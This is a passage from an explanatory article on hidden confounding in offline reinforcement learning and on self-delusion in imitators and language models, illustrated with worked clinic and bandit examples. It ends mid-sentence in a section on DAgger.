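# Unobserved confounding in offline reinforcement learning from logged behaviour

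## Logged decisions and the variables missing from the log

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from a fixed log of past decisions, without trying any actions itself. This appeals to people in medicine, driving and robotics, where large records often exist and trial and error is slow, expensive or dangerous. But whoever made the decisions often knew something that nobody wrote down. A doctor may have had an impression of how frail a patient was, or a driver may have known there was ice on the road. An unrecorded factor that influenced both the decision and what followed it is called a hidden confounder.

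*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives an example from driving. Unrecorded road or weather conditions affect both how a driver brakes and how likely an accident is. Hard braking and accidents may then appear together in the log, and a program trained on the log may learn to treat braking as a cause of accidents.

### Policies, episodes and logs

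Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step an agent (the program or person deciding) observes a state s, chooses an action a, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one patient's course of treatment. The value of a policy is its average total reward per episode, usually with later rewards weighted down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

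The behaviour policy is the rule, often a human's, that chose the actions in the log. If the log includes rewards, a learner can look for a policy that would earn more reward than the behaviour policy did, which is the usual aim of offline reinforcement learning. It can also estimate what a proposed policy would earn, which is off-policy evaluation. If the log contains only an expert's demonstrations, without rewards, the learner can still try to act as the expert did, which is imitation learning.

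Most offline methods estimate the reward of action a in state s by averaging the rewards that followed a in s in the log, and they estimate the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) the same way. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) point out in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this works when no unmeasured confounder affects both the action and its consequences, and that researchers often assume this implicitly by adopting the MDP as their model.

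### A harmful treatment with a good record

Take a clinic where each patient's underlying health U is good or bad with probability 1/2. The doctors can judge it, but the log has no column for it. They treat 90% of the patients in good health and 10% of the others, perhaps because the treatment is hard on the frail. In good health the chance of recovery is 0.7 with treatment and 0.8 without. In bad health it is 0.2 with treatment and 0.3 without. So the treatment lowers everyone's chance by 0.1. For a thousand typical patients the full picture, health included, is this:

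| Health | Treatment | Patients | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | 450 | 315 |
| Good | No | 50 | 40 |
| Bad | Yes | 50 | 10 |
| Bad | No | 450 | 135 |

The log records only the treatment and the outcome. Of the 500 treated patients, 325 recovered, a rate of 0.65. Of the 500 untreated patients, 175 recovered, a rate of 0.35. Anyone who takes the difference between those rates as the effect of the treatment will conclude that every patient should be treated.

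The same figures follow from the probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the share of treated patients who are in good health is

P(good | treated) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

and by the same rule the share among the untreated is 0.1. The recovery rates in the log are therefore

P(recovery | treated) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65

P(recovery | untreated) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35

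Now suppose the clinic treats everyone, or no one. The patients who walk in are still half in good health and half in bad, so the rates become

Treat everyone: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

Treat no one: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

In the log, treated patients recover 30 percentage points more often than untreated patients, even though the treatment itself lowers recovery by 10 points. Good health raises recovery by 50 points, and 90% of treated patients were in good health, compared with 10% of untreated patients. This 80-point difference in health adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 points, to the treatment's apparent advantage.

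A learner that takes the log at face value would lower the clinic's recovery rate from the doctors' 0.50 to 0.45, while treating no one would raise it to 0.55. An imitator that does not observe health, and treats a random half of the patients because the doctors treated half, would also get 0.50. It matches the doctors only because the treatment does equal harm in both groups, so the recovery rate does not depend on who gets it. When the doctors' private knowledge improves their choices, an imitator without that knowledge loses the benefit.

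Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give a more extreme example of a clinic. The hidden variable is age, scaled to be uniform between 0 and 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to everyone aged 0.8 or more and treatment 1 to everyone younger. A patient recovers if their age is below 0.4 under treatment 0, or below 0.4 − Δ under treatment 1. With Δ = 0.2, 40% of patients would recover if everyone received treatment 0, but only 20% if everyone received treatment 1. In the log, treatment 1 has a recovery rate of 25% and treatment 0 has a rate of zero, because only the oldest patients received treatment 0.

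The error can also go in the opposite direction. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which experienced doctors reserve aggressive treatment for patients they sense are gravely ill, so a beneficial treatment is associated with bad outcomes in the data. The direction of the error depends on how the doctors chose treatments, which is not recorded in the log.

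### Observing an action and setting it

The 0.65 is a conditional probability, the rate of recovery among people the doctors chose to treat. The 0.45 is the probability of recovery under an intervention, written do(a), which sets the action from outside so that it carries no information about its usual causes.

A causal graph helps to distinguish the two. Its variables are joined by arrows that never form a loop, and each arrow means that one variable directly influences another. The clinic's graph has three arrows: health → treatment, health → recovery and treatment → recovery. Following Judea Pearl, Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, define an intervention as surgery on the graph that deletes every arrow pointing into the action, fixes the action's value and leaves the rest unchanged. In the clinic, this removes health → treatment. Deploying a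 policy is the same operation with a rule in place of a fixed value. Bareinboim and colleagues write this as do(π), meaning that the policy π replaces the behaviour policy and every other mechanism stays the same.

For a state s, an action a and a hidden variable u, the two expected rewards are, as da Costa Cunha and colleagues set them out,

E[R | s, a] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s, a)

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s)

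The two lines differ only in the last factor, the weights on u. In the first line, the weights shift to 0.9 and 0.1 for the treated patients because the behaviour policy's choice of action depended on u. In the second line, they stay at 0.5 and 0.5. If the choice had not depended on u, the two lines would be equal.

The second line is also a recipe, provided that u is in the log. Treatment and recovery are associated along two routes in the clinic's graph, the direct arrow and the detour treatment ← health → recovery. A path like the detour, which leaves the action against an arrow that points into it, is a back-door path. Back-door adjustment takes recorded variables z that block every such path and that the action does not itself affect. It computes the outcome rate separately for each value of z, then averages those rates with the weights that z has among all patients in state s, whether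 treated or not:

P(r | s, do(a)) = Σ P(r | s, a, z) · P(z | s), summed over the values of z

With the health column restored, this formula gives 0.45 and 0.55. Adjusting for more variables does not always help, because adjusting for a common effect of treatment and outcome, such as whether the patient later returned to complain, can create an association where there was none.

A quantity is identifiable when unlimited logged data, together with the stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. The effect of the treatment is identifiable if the log includes health, but otherwise identifying it requires a further assumption to replace the missing variable.

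### Why a longer log does not help

In a second, hypothetical clinic, health affects neither treatment nor recovery, half of the patients receive the treatment, and the treatment raises the chance of recovery from 0.35 to 0.65. Its log has the same distribution as the first clinic's. Each clinic is a compatible world, meaning a complete model, including the hidden variable, that reproduces the distribution of the log. Treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 0.45 in the first clinic and 0.65 in the second. No calculation on the log could tell the clinics apart, even with a million more rows, because the rows would follow the same distribution in both.

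The extra rows do shrink the margin of error. With 500 treated patients, the standard error of their recovery rate is about 0.02, and with 500,000 it is below 0.001. As the sample grows, the estimate converges on 0.65 and the confidence interval rules out the correct answer more firmly.

Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, prove that logs of many-step episodes may not determine a new policy's value when there is unobserved confounding. They construct two confounded MDPs, each with its own behaviour policy, whose logs have the same distribution. A new policy's value differs by 2εH between the two MDPs, where H is the number of steps and ε is a parameter of the construction that can approach 1/2. Values lie between 0 and H, so the difference can be nearly as large as the whole range. A gap that large requires the behaviour policy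 to depend very strongly on the confounder. Assuming a limit on that dependence narrows the gap but does not eliminate it, so an analyst can then give at most a range for the value.

Unobserved confounding is easy to confuse with a better-known problem in offline learning, which is that a log holds little evidence about actions the behaviour policy seldom took. If the doctors had treated only five patients in a thousand, the estimated recovery rate under treatment would be close to a guess. The usual safeguard is an overlap condition, which *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) defines as a requirement that the behaviour policy give every action at least some fixed positive probability, whatever the history so far.

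Poor coverage, unlike confounding, shows up in a count of the logged actions, and it eases as the log grows, so long as the action has some chance of occurring. The doctors treated half of their patients, the most even split possible between two actions, yet the comparison still ranks those actions in the wrong order. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) similarly states that, in learned control, data from a competent policy with good coverage of the actions should lead to near-optimal behaviour, but only if there are no unobserved confounders.

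The standard remedy for thin coverage does not fix unobserved confounding either. Pessimistic methods, which Liao and colleagues build on, rank policies by a cautious lower estimate of their value. With 500 patients in each group, the lower ends of the 95% intervals are about 0.61 for treating and 0.31 for not treating, so a pessimistic learner still treats everyone.

Unobserved confounding and poor coverage can also occur together, even when each treatment is reasonably common in the log. In the clinic that Bareinboim and colleagues describe, age completely determines the treatment. The two treatments went to 20% and 80% of patients, but adding an age column to the log would not make back-door adjustment possible. The adjustment needs the recovery rate of older patients under treatment 1, and no older patient received that treatment.

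### When the confounder is drawn, what it affects and who sees it

How a hidden confounder varies within an episode determines which remedies can work. Episode-fixed confounders stay constant throughout. Kausik and colleagues give as examples a demographic characteristic and a pre-existing condition that does not change during treatment. Per-step confounders are drawn independently at every step. Examples are an accident in the middle of treatment and a supply shock that moves the price of oil. Other confounders fall between these two kinds and change with the history of the episode. For instance, earlier side effects may make a patient less willing to keep taking the pills.

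When a hidden variable stays fixed throughout each episode, the task is a contextual MDP, which is a family of MDPs with one for each value of the hidden variable, or context. The clinic's two health groups are two such MDPs. The log would be reliable within either group, but pooling the groups introduces confounding. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) notes that when the behaviour policy can use the hidden context, variation in the samples reflects both the action and the context.

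Whether a hidden variable is fixed for an episode or redrawn at each step matters because a fixed variable makes the decisions within an episode correlated. Suppose the clinic sees each patient twice and the doctors decide by the same odds each time. If health is fixed, a patient who got the treatment on the first visit gets it on the second with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If health is redrawn between visits, the probability is 0.5. A learner can use such correlations to sort episodes by their hidden context. Kausik and colleagues give an evaluation method that does this for episode-fixed confounders and converges on the true value under its assumptions. For per-step confounders, they prove that a limit on how strongly the confounder influenced the behaviour policy is not enough to make such convergence possible.

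In the general model of Li and colleagues, a hidden variable at each step affects the action, the reward and the next state. Many authors assume it does not affect the reward, since the system's designer often computes the reward from observable quantities. That assumption is harder to justify for transitions, and an error there carries forward into every later step.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a store whose stock is either full or empty. An unrecorded operational error occurs on 90% of days and affects the manager's restocking decision, that day's profit and the next day's stock. In the log, when the stock is empty and the manager does not restock, the stock is full the next day in 10% of cases. If a program declines to restock regardless of the error, the figure is 82%. Expected profit on such a day is 0.1 in the log and 0.82 under the intervention. The example is artificial,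 since stock should not refill itself, but it shows that a single unrecorded variable can distort both the transition probabilities and the rewards of an MDP estimated from the log.

A variable that affects only the actions is not a confounder. If the doctors had decided by mood, and their mood had no effect on recovery, the treated and untreated groups would have been equally healthy to begin with, and the log's comparison would have been correct.

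Then there is the matter of who sees the variable.

| Behaviour policy | Learner in training | Agent in use | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees it | Sees it | Sees it | An ordinary part of the state |
| Sees it | Sees it | Does not | Runtime confounding: value identifiable, given overlap |
| Sees it | Does not | Does not | Hidden confounding, as in the clinic |
| Does not | Does not | Does not | Partial observability without confounding |

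Runtime confounding is the name Kim and colleagues use for a variable that the log contains but the deployed agent may not use, such as socioeconomic data that a clinical tool must ignore to avoid discriminating. Off-policy evaluation then works by reweighting. Each logged outcome counts in proportion to π(a) / b(a | u), the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy b. To evaluate "treat everyone", a treated patient in good health gets weight 1/0.9 and one in bad health 1/0.1:

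0.45 × 0.7 / 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 0.45

People who build such tools often delete the forbidden column before the analysis. The denominator is then 0.5 for everybody, and the sum is 0.45 × 0.7 / 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.65, which is the confounded figure again. In this clinic, withholding treatment is the better choice in both groups, so the deployed agent loses nothing by not seeing health, and all the harm comes from the learner not seeing it.

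Schulte and Poupart describe the third row of the table as a failure of "observation-equivalence", meaning that the actor and the learner have different information. An athlete knows whether she is injured when she decides to shoot, but a coach who studies the recordings may not. Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent that learns from its own trials avoids the problem because it has access to whatever its actions were based on.

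Li and colleagues reproduced the coach's problem in the video game Pong. A trained agent that saw the whole screen supplied the demonstrations, while the learners saw a version with the opponent masked. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is in a corner and cannot return it, so centre shots appear stronger than they are. Two deep Q-networks (neural networks that estimate the value of each action) trained on the masked recordings, and neither learned to play effectively. A third that practised directly in the masked game also failed, so the mask alone explains much of the result. Li and colleagues write that the confounded demonstrations made learning worse, although they note in a caption that the baseline curves overlap.

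In the last row, the behaviour policy ignored the variable, so there were no hidden reasons for the logged actions. A standard evaluation method can still be wrong if the variable persists or changes with the history, because the recorded state is then no longer enough to predict what follows. Kausik and colleagues prove that the error can grow in proportion to the length of the episode.

A learner in the clinic's position can make two separate mistakes. It can misjudge what an action does, because the log mixes the effect of the treatment with the doctors' reasons for giving it. It can also misread its own actions once it starts choosing them. A doctor's decision to treat is evidence about the patient's health, and it raises the probability of good health from 0.5 to 0.9. When an agent that cannot see health decides to treat, the probability stays at 0.5, because its decision did not depend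 on the patient's health. If the agent raises its estimate to 0.9 anyway, it has taken its own action as evidence about a variable it never saw, an error known as self-delusion.

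## Why an agent mistakes its own actions for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of self-delusion. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A program learns from a record of many rounds, which lists the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

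The program does well as a predictor. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. After the expert opens box 1, the program infers that the prize is there, and it is right every time.

When the program takes the expert's place, its model gives both boxes the same probability, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it feeds that choice back into the model as though the expert had made it, the model's probability that the prize is in box 1 rises to 1, because the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there. The same would have happened with box 2 if the program had picked that instead. The real chance of a prize is still 1/2. If a frog turns up, the model can't be corrected, because it gave that event a probability of zero and Bayes' rule then requires a division by zero.

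The expert had to know where the prize was before choosing a box, but the program chose without knowing. Its choice was therefore an intervention, do(a), which can change what the program should expect to happen next but not what it should believe about where the prize already was. This depends on the causal graph. If someone waited for the program to choose and then always put the prize in that box, the program could correctly infer from choosing box 1 that the prize was there.

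### One extra factor in Bayes' rule

Write u for the hidden variable, a for the action and o for what the agent observes afterwards. Ortega and colleagues compare two ways of updating a belief about u:

P(u | a, o) ∝ P(u) · P(a | u) · P(o | u, a)

P(u | do(a), o) ∝ P(u) · P(o | u, a)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each value by the sum over all values of u gives probabilities. The two lines differ in the factor P(a | u), which is the probability that the expert would have taken action a if the hidden variable were u. This factor should be included when the expert chose the action, because the action is then evidence about u, but not when an agent chose it without seeing u.

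Each line gives an imitator. Both imitators act by averaging over what the expert would do for each value of u, weighted by their current belief:

π(a | history) = Σᵤ P(u | history) · P(a | u)

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan et al., 2022) uses "conditional policy" for the imitator that updates by the first line and "interventional policy" for the one that updates by the second. If the confounder stays fixed throughout an episode, the conditional policy multiplies in another factor P(a | u) at every step, so the error can build up.

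An agent that samples from the interventional policy in effect guesses a value of u from its current belief, then acts as the expert would if the guess were right. This is Thompson sampling, a known method for learning by trial. Ortega and colleagues note that it converges to the expert's policy under broad conditions, though Vuorio and colleagues add that it may find u more slowly than an agent that deliberately runs experiments.

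Control engineers rarely meet this problem. They treat an action as a setting they choose and never assign it a probability, so they use the second line without thinking about it. The problem arises when one model learns to predict actions and observations together, as a sequence model does, and then generates the actions itself.

### Five arms and a failed pull

A multi-armed bandit is a row of levers, or arms, that pay out with different unknown probabilities. In Ortega and colleagues' version, the best of five arms pays with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and pulls each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator does not know which arm is best, so it starts by giving each arm a probability of 1/5 of being the best.

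Suppose the agent pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. The conditional policy gives the hypothesis "arm 3 is best" a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and gives each other arm 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The odds are 2 to 1 in favour of arm 3 over any other single arm, and the probability that arm 3 is best rises from 0.20 to 0.33. The interventional policy leaves out the action probabilities, 0.6 and 0.1. Its weights are 0.25 for arm 3 and 0.75 for each other arm, so the odds for arm 3 over any other single arm are 1 to 3, and the probability that arm 3 is best falls to 0.08.

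The chance of pulling arm 3 again is 0.6 times the probability that it is best, plus 0.1 times the probability that it is not.

| After one pull of arm 3 | Conditional policy | Interventional policy |
|---|---|---|
| No reward: belief that arm 3 is best | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| No reward: chance of pulling it again | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Reward: belief that arm 3 is best | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Reward: chance of pulling it again | 0.51 | 0.31 |

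With each further failure on arm 3, the conditional policy doubles its odds in favour of that arm over any other, because it multiplies them by 6 for having pulled the arm and divides them by 3 for the missing reward. The interventional policy only divides by 3. After five failures in a row, the conditional policy's odds are 32 to 1, and it pulls arm 3 again with probability 0.54. The interventional policy's odds are 1 to 243, and it pulls arm 3 with probability 0.10, about as often as the expert pulls an arm it knows to be bad.

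Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each policy, in which arm 1 is the best. In one run, the conditional policy pulled arm 3 on 19 of the 20 rounds, although that arm gave a reward only five times. In another it spent most of its pulls on arm 2, and in the third it found arm 1. The interventional policy switched between arms at first in all three runs, but by the last five rounds it pulled arm 1 almost every time.

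### Why a small change can tip an imitator into latching

This repetition of past actions is known as latching. Engineers had seen it in driving systems well before 2021. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) lists earlier reports of it in steering, braking and acceleration, where developers had given a model its own history to try to make up for missing information.

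Swamy and colleagues write the two posteriors for a contextual MDP:

p_off(u | history) ∝ P(u) · Πᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, u) · P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, u)

p_on(u | history) ∝ P(u) · Πᵢ P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, u)

Π means the product over all past steps. "Off" marks off-policy methods, which learn only from recorded demonstrations, and "on" marks on-policy methods, which also learn from what happens when the learner acts. The formulas are the same conditional and interventional posteriors as before, with a state added.

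Their experiment used a five-armed bandit in which they could vary how often the expert chose a wrong arm and how often the feedback was wrong. They ran each learner for 2,000 steps, averaged over 100 trials, and checked whether it still made more mistakes than the expert. The interventional learner matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information at all. The conditional learner matched it in some settings and failed in others, with a sharp border between them. Where it failed, it kept pulling the arm it had picked at random on the first step, so it was right in about one episode out of five. (The appendix gives the pass mark as a success rate of at least the expert's *error* rate minus 0.12. That looks like a slip, since it does not fit the description in the main text.)

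A short calculation on this kind of bandit shows why the border is sharp. Let p be the probability that the expert pulls the best arm, q the probability that it pulls any particular other arm, and e the chance, below one half, that the feedback is wrong. Suppose the conditional policy has become nearly certain of a wrong arm. It now pulls that arm with probability p and the truly best arm with probability q. Its own pulls push the logarithm of the odds further towards the wrong arm by an average per step of

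(p − q) · ln(p / q)

and the feedback pushes it back by

(p + q) · (1 − 2e) · ln((1 − e) / e)

If the first number is larger, the false belief tends to grow with every step, so a longer episode does not correct it. This is the case in the bandit of Ortega and colleagues, where the numbers are 0.90 and 0.38. If the second is larger, the policy eventually corrects the belief. A small change in p or e can change which number is larger and so reverse the long-run result.

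| Expert pulls the best arm | A false belief can last if feedback is wrong more often than |
|---|---|
| 90% of the time | about 3% |
| 60% of the time | about 14% |
| 40% of the time | about 27% |

A more reliable expert is more dangerous to copy in this way. A reliable expert's choices are strong evidence about the hidden variable, and the conditional policy treats its own choices as equally strong evidence. Swamy and colleagues found the same pattern. As they made the expert noisier, the conditional learner succeeded over a wider range of feedback errors.

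Vuorio and colleagues used the bandit problem of Ortega and colleagues to test whether a neural network would learn something more sensible than the conditional policy. They trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to predict the expert's next action, and generated fresh demonstrations for every update so that it could not memorise a small dataset. Over ten training runs, the network closely matched the exact conditional policy on both the expert's episodes and its own. The problem came from predicting the expert well, so more data or a bigger network would only bring it closer to the same policy.

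Swamy and colleagues also trained simulated robots. In the first task, a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah had to run at a target speed, drawn between 0 and 3 at the start of each episode. The expert saw the target, but the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slow. In the second, a four-legged robot called Ant had a target between 0 and 1.5, which the learner could not see for the first 200 steps. The average return was 560 for the HalfCheetah expert and 300 for the Ant expert. Each cloned learner trained on 25 demonstrations, and some also saw the last five states and four actions.

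In both tasks, the history made the cloned policies worse on average. Learners trained with DAgger, a method that collects the expert's choice of action in situations the learner has reached, showed no such sharp decline, and they eventually predicted the expert's actions better with a history than without one. This fits the account of latching, but it is weaker evidence than the bandit because each average comes from four training runs and DAgger also helps with distribution shift. In distribution shift, a learner's small errors lead it into situations missing from the demonstrations, which can happen even when nothing is hidden.

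### When the mistake costs little

The extra factor does little harm if the observations quickly reveal which arm is best. Suppose the best arm paid 99% of the time and the others 1%. After a failed pull, the conditional policy would weigh 0.6 × 0.01 against 0.1 × 0.99, and would drop the arm almost as readily as the interventional policy. Ortega and colleagues expect this to hold for many practical tasks, because a rich observation such as a camera image often reveals which task the agent is facing. If the agent observes u directly, the two policies are identical.

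An expert who acts almost at random is also safe to copy in this respect, because P(a | u) is then nearly the same for every u and cancels out. Vuorio and colleagues varied the noise in both the expert's choices and the bandit environment, and found that the conditional policy matched the expert only when the expert's choices were noisier.

The problem is harder when a hidden variable always affects the expert but seldom affects anything the agent can observe. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down when there may be ice. A car that imitates them without the forecast might infer from its own high speed that there is no ice. It could detect the mistake only on stretches where the ice makes a difference, and by then it may be too late to slow down safely.

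### Is this a different problem from ordinary confounding?

In a footnote, Ortega and colleagues state that self-delusion is "unrelated to the problem arising from observational confounding". The clinic example with the missing health column is a good test of this claim.

With a single visit, an agent that treats a patient and then takes its own choice as a sign of good health will predict recovery with probability 0.65, the same misleading rate as in the log. In this case, self-delusion and confounding both give this wrong number because health influenced the doctors' choices.

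They also depend on the same arrows in the causal graph. Suppose again that the doctors had decided by mood, and that the mood lasted through both of a patient's visits. A conditional imitator would treat at random on the first visit, take that choice as evidence of its own mood, and repeat it on the second visit with probability 0.82. The doctors repeated their choices just as often, and recovery doesn't depend on mood, so the imitator's episodes would follow the same distribution as theirs. The imitator's inference about its mood is baseless, but such an inference distorts the outcome only when the hidden variable is a true confounder.

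Still, an agent can make either mistake without the other. If the log includes a health column, a learner can work out the treatment's true effect, but an agent that cannot see health in use may still misread its own first treatment when the patient comes back. Conversely, an agent that never updates on its own actions may still believe the 0.65 because it took the figure straight from the log. The footnote is right that these are two errors, one made when estimating effects and the other when updating beliefs, but it goes too far in calling them unrelated.

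Correcting self-delusion from a log requires dealing with the confounding in the log first. To use the interventional formula, an agent needs P(o | u, a) and P(a | u) for each value of u, and a log without u provides neither directly. Ortega and colleagues call learning from recorded demonstrations alone an open problem and say that it needs assumptions about the confounder.

A third problem, causal confusion, often comes up in the same discussions. A car's brake light comes on when the driver brakes, so an imitator that sees the dashboard may learn to brake whenever the light is already on. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats causal confusion and self-delusion as cases of one model. In the braking example, the hidden cause of both the braking and the light is the hazard on the road. Vuorio and colleagues distinguish the two problems because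 research on causal confusion usually assumes that the imitator sees the full state but relies on the wrong part of it. The distinction affects the remedy, because an imitator can learn to ignore a brake light, but ignoring inputs will not help it detect ice that it cannot see.

### Language models that read their own text

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. When it writes, it adds each word to its input. Ortega and colleagues argue that this can lead to self-delusion, because the model treats its own words as evidence about a hidden variable u. Here, u is whatever the human writers of the training text knew or intended that the model cannot see.

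An imagined conversation at a fast-food counter illustrates how a model can mistake its own actions for evidence. A customer asks what is on the menu, and the model answers that there are cheeseburgers. The customer corrects it, saying that there are tacos. The model agrees, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. In human writing, a flat statement about a menu usually comes from someone who has seen the menu. The model's first answer was a guess, but once it is in the input, the model treats it as if it came from someone who had seen the menu.

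Suppose a user supplies the first and third words of a text and the model supplies the second. The correct update is

P(u | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(u) · P(x₁ | u) · P(x₃ | u, x₁, x₂)

The model's word x₂ has no factor of its own, but it appears in the last factor because the user's reply to it is evidence. A model trained only to predict text would include the missing factor P(x₂ | u, x₁). To avoid that, it would have to learn to treat each word differently depending on who wrote it. Ortega and colleagues also warn that training a new model on text produced by an earlier one would confirm the earlier model's errors.

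This argument was not backed by an experiment on a language model, but several later tests bear on it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. They then planted wrong totals in the models' earlier answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, but not planted errors, even when they had more than 200 billion parameters.

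Nothing in this task is hidden from the model, since the list and the words are all in the input, although the result looks like self-delusion. If there is a hidden variable, it is something like the carelessness of whoever wrote the earlier answers. That would be closer to the doctors' mood than to their knowledge of a patient's health, because carelessness does not change the correct total. A model that continues a careless transcript carelessly may be imitating people faithfully, even though it is not doing what the user wants.

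Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right rather than merely continue the text, or that the models may be paying less attention to their earlier answers, since their reasoning did not refer back to them. Removing the history also helped models that do not reason first. The difficulty of each step seems to matter too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that Qwen3 models in the same range of sizes could maintain a written counter that only went up by one each turn.

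*Pigeonholing* (2026) examined whether a model's initial confidence protects it from the effects of mistakes in its earlier turns. For Gemma2 9B, the correlation between accuracy on a problem with and without those mistakes was 0.30 after two mistakes and about zero after ten, by which point accuracy without mistakes was almost no use for predicting accuracy with them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested on a different set of problems, the correlation after two mistakes was 0.73, which suggests that some models are much steadier than others.

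Bandit tasks are closer to the original theory. A language model can play a bandit by reading a list of past pulls and rewards. Learning from that list without changing the model's weights is a simple form of in-context reinforcement learning. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 chose between two arms that gave rewards equally often. They nearly always began with the same arm and then tended to stick with whichever arm they had chosen, while human players split their choices about evenly.

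Sticking with an arm does not prove self-delusion, because a greedy agent may also settle on the first arm that gives a reward and never try the rest. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes language models trained on bandits that picked the best arm either almost always or hardly ever within an episode. The bandit experiments on latching produced much the same split, but the paper attributes its result to the models stopping exploration too soon. The two behaviours differ in how the agent responds to failure. A greedy agent gives up an arm when its average reward drops below another's, whereas the conditional policy in the five-armed bandit becomes more likely to choose the failing arm again.

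In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) generated histories with a random policy on a ten-armed bandit, then repeated the last action up to 100 times. How often an arm was pulled in such a history is no evidence of how good it is. Gemma2 2B nevertheless chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even when it paid badly. The larger Gemma2 27B did so only 14% of the time and acted greedily instead. Training the small model on rewards from its own play reduced the rate from 70% to 35% for histories with up to ten repetitions, but the model still often chose the most frequent arm after long ones.

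They also had the small model copy an expert, and its results came close to the expert's. The expert was UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate of its reward. UCB uses only past pulls and rewards, which the model could also see. For a given history, P(a | u) is therefore the same whichever arm is best, and the factor that causes self-delusion cancels.

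## Learning to infer the hidden variable when imitating an expert

An imitator can learn the interventional policy even though the log omits the hidden variable u. This is easiest if the imitator can ask the expert what to do during its own episodes, and harder if it can only act in the environment. With demonstrations alone, it can learn the policy in theory, but only under strong assumptions.

### Asking the expert

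Ortega and colleagues propose a method called counterfactual teaching, which trains a network with a memory over many episodes. Each episode runs as follows:

1. The trainer draws a value of u and shows it to the expert but not to the learner.
2. The learner gives a probability to each action the expert might take, then samples its own action from those probabilities.
3. The expert, who knows u, names the action they would take at this point. The learner's loss is −log of the probability it gave to that answer.
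4. The learner's own action goes to the environment, and the expert's answer is thrown away. The learner adds its action and the resulting observation to its memory and returns to step 2.

The five-armed bandit shows why the expert's answers remove the bias. If the expert plays 25,000 episodes and an untrained learner that picks its first arm at random plays another 25,000, each set has 5,000 episodes that begin with arm 3.

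| Episodes that begin with arm 3 | Expert pulled it | Learner pulled it |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 is the best arm | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, no reward | 750 | 250 |
| Another arm is the best | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Of these, no reward | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Share of the unrewarded in which arm 3 is best | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Share of the unrewarded in which the expert would pull arm 3 next | 0.27 | 0.14 |

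A network trained on the expert's own episodes learns the conditional policy (0.27), while one trained on the expert's answers in the learner's episodes learns the interventional policy (0.14). The expert follows the same rule in both columns. The values differ because the expert mostly starts with arm 3 when it is the best arm, while the learner starts with it equally often whichever arm is best.

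The same holds for longer histories. Among all training episodes with a given history, the share with hidden value u is proportional to

P(u) · Πₜ P(learner picks aₜ | earlier history) · P(oₜ | u, aₜ)

The learner never saw u, so the middle factor is the same for every u and cancels, leaving the interventional posterior. The log loss is lowest when the learner's probabilities equal the true frequencies of the expert's answers, so training leads to the interventional policy. Ortega and colleagues prove this for a network flexible enough to represent that policy.

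DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is older and very similar. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced it and tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. The learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations. It then acts, the expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. During collection, the expert may also share the controls. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the policy that collects the data in round t as

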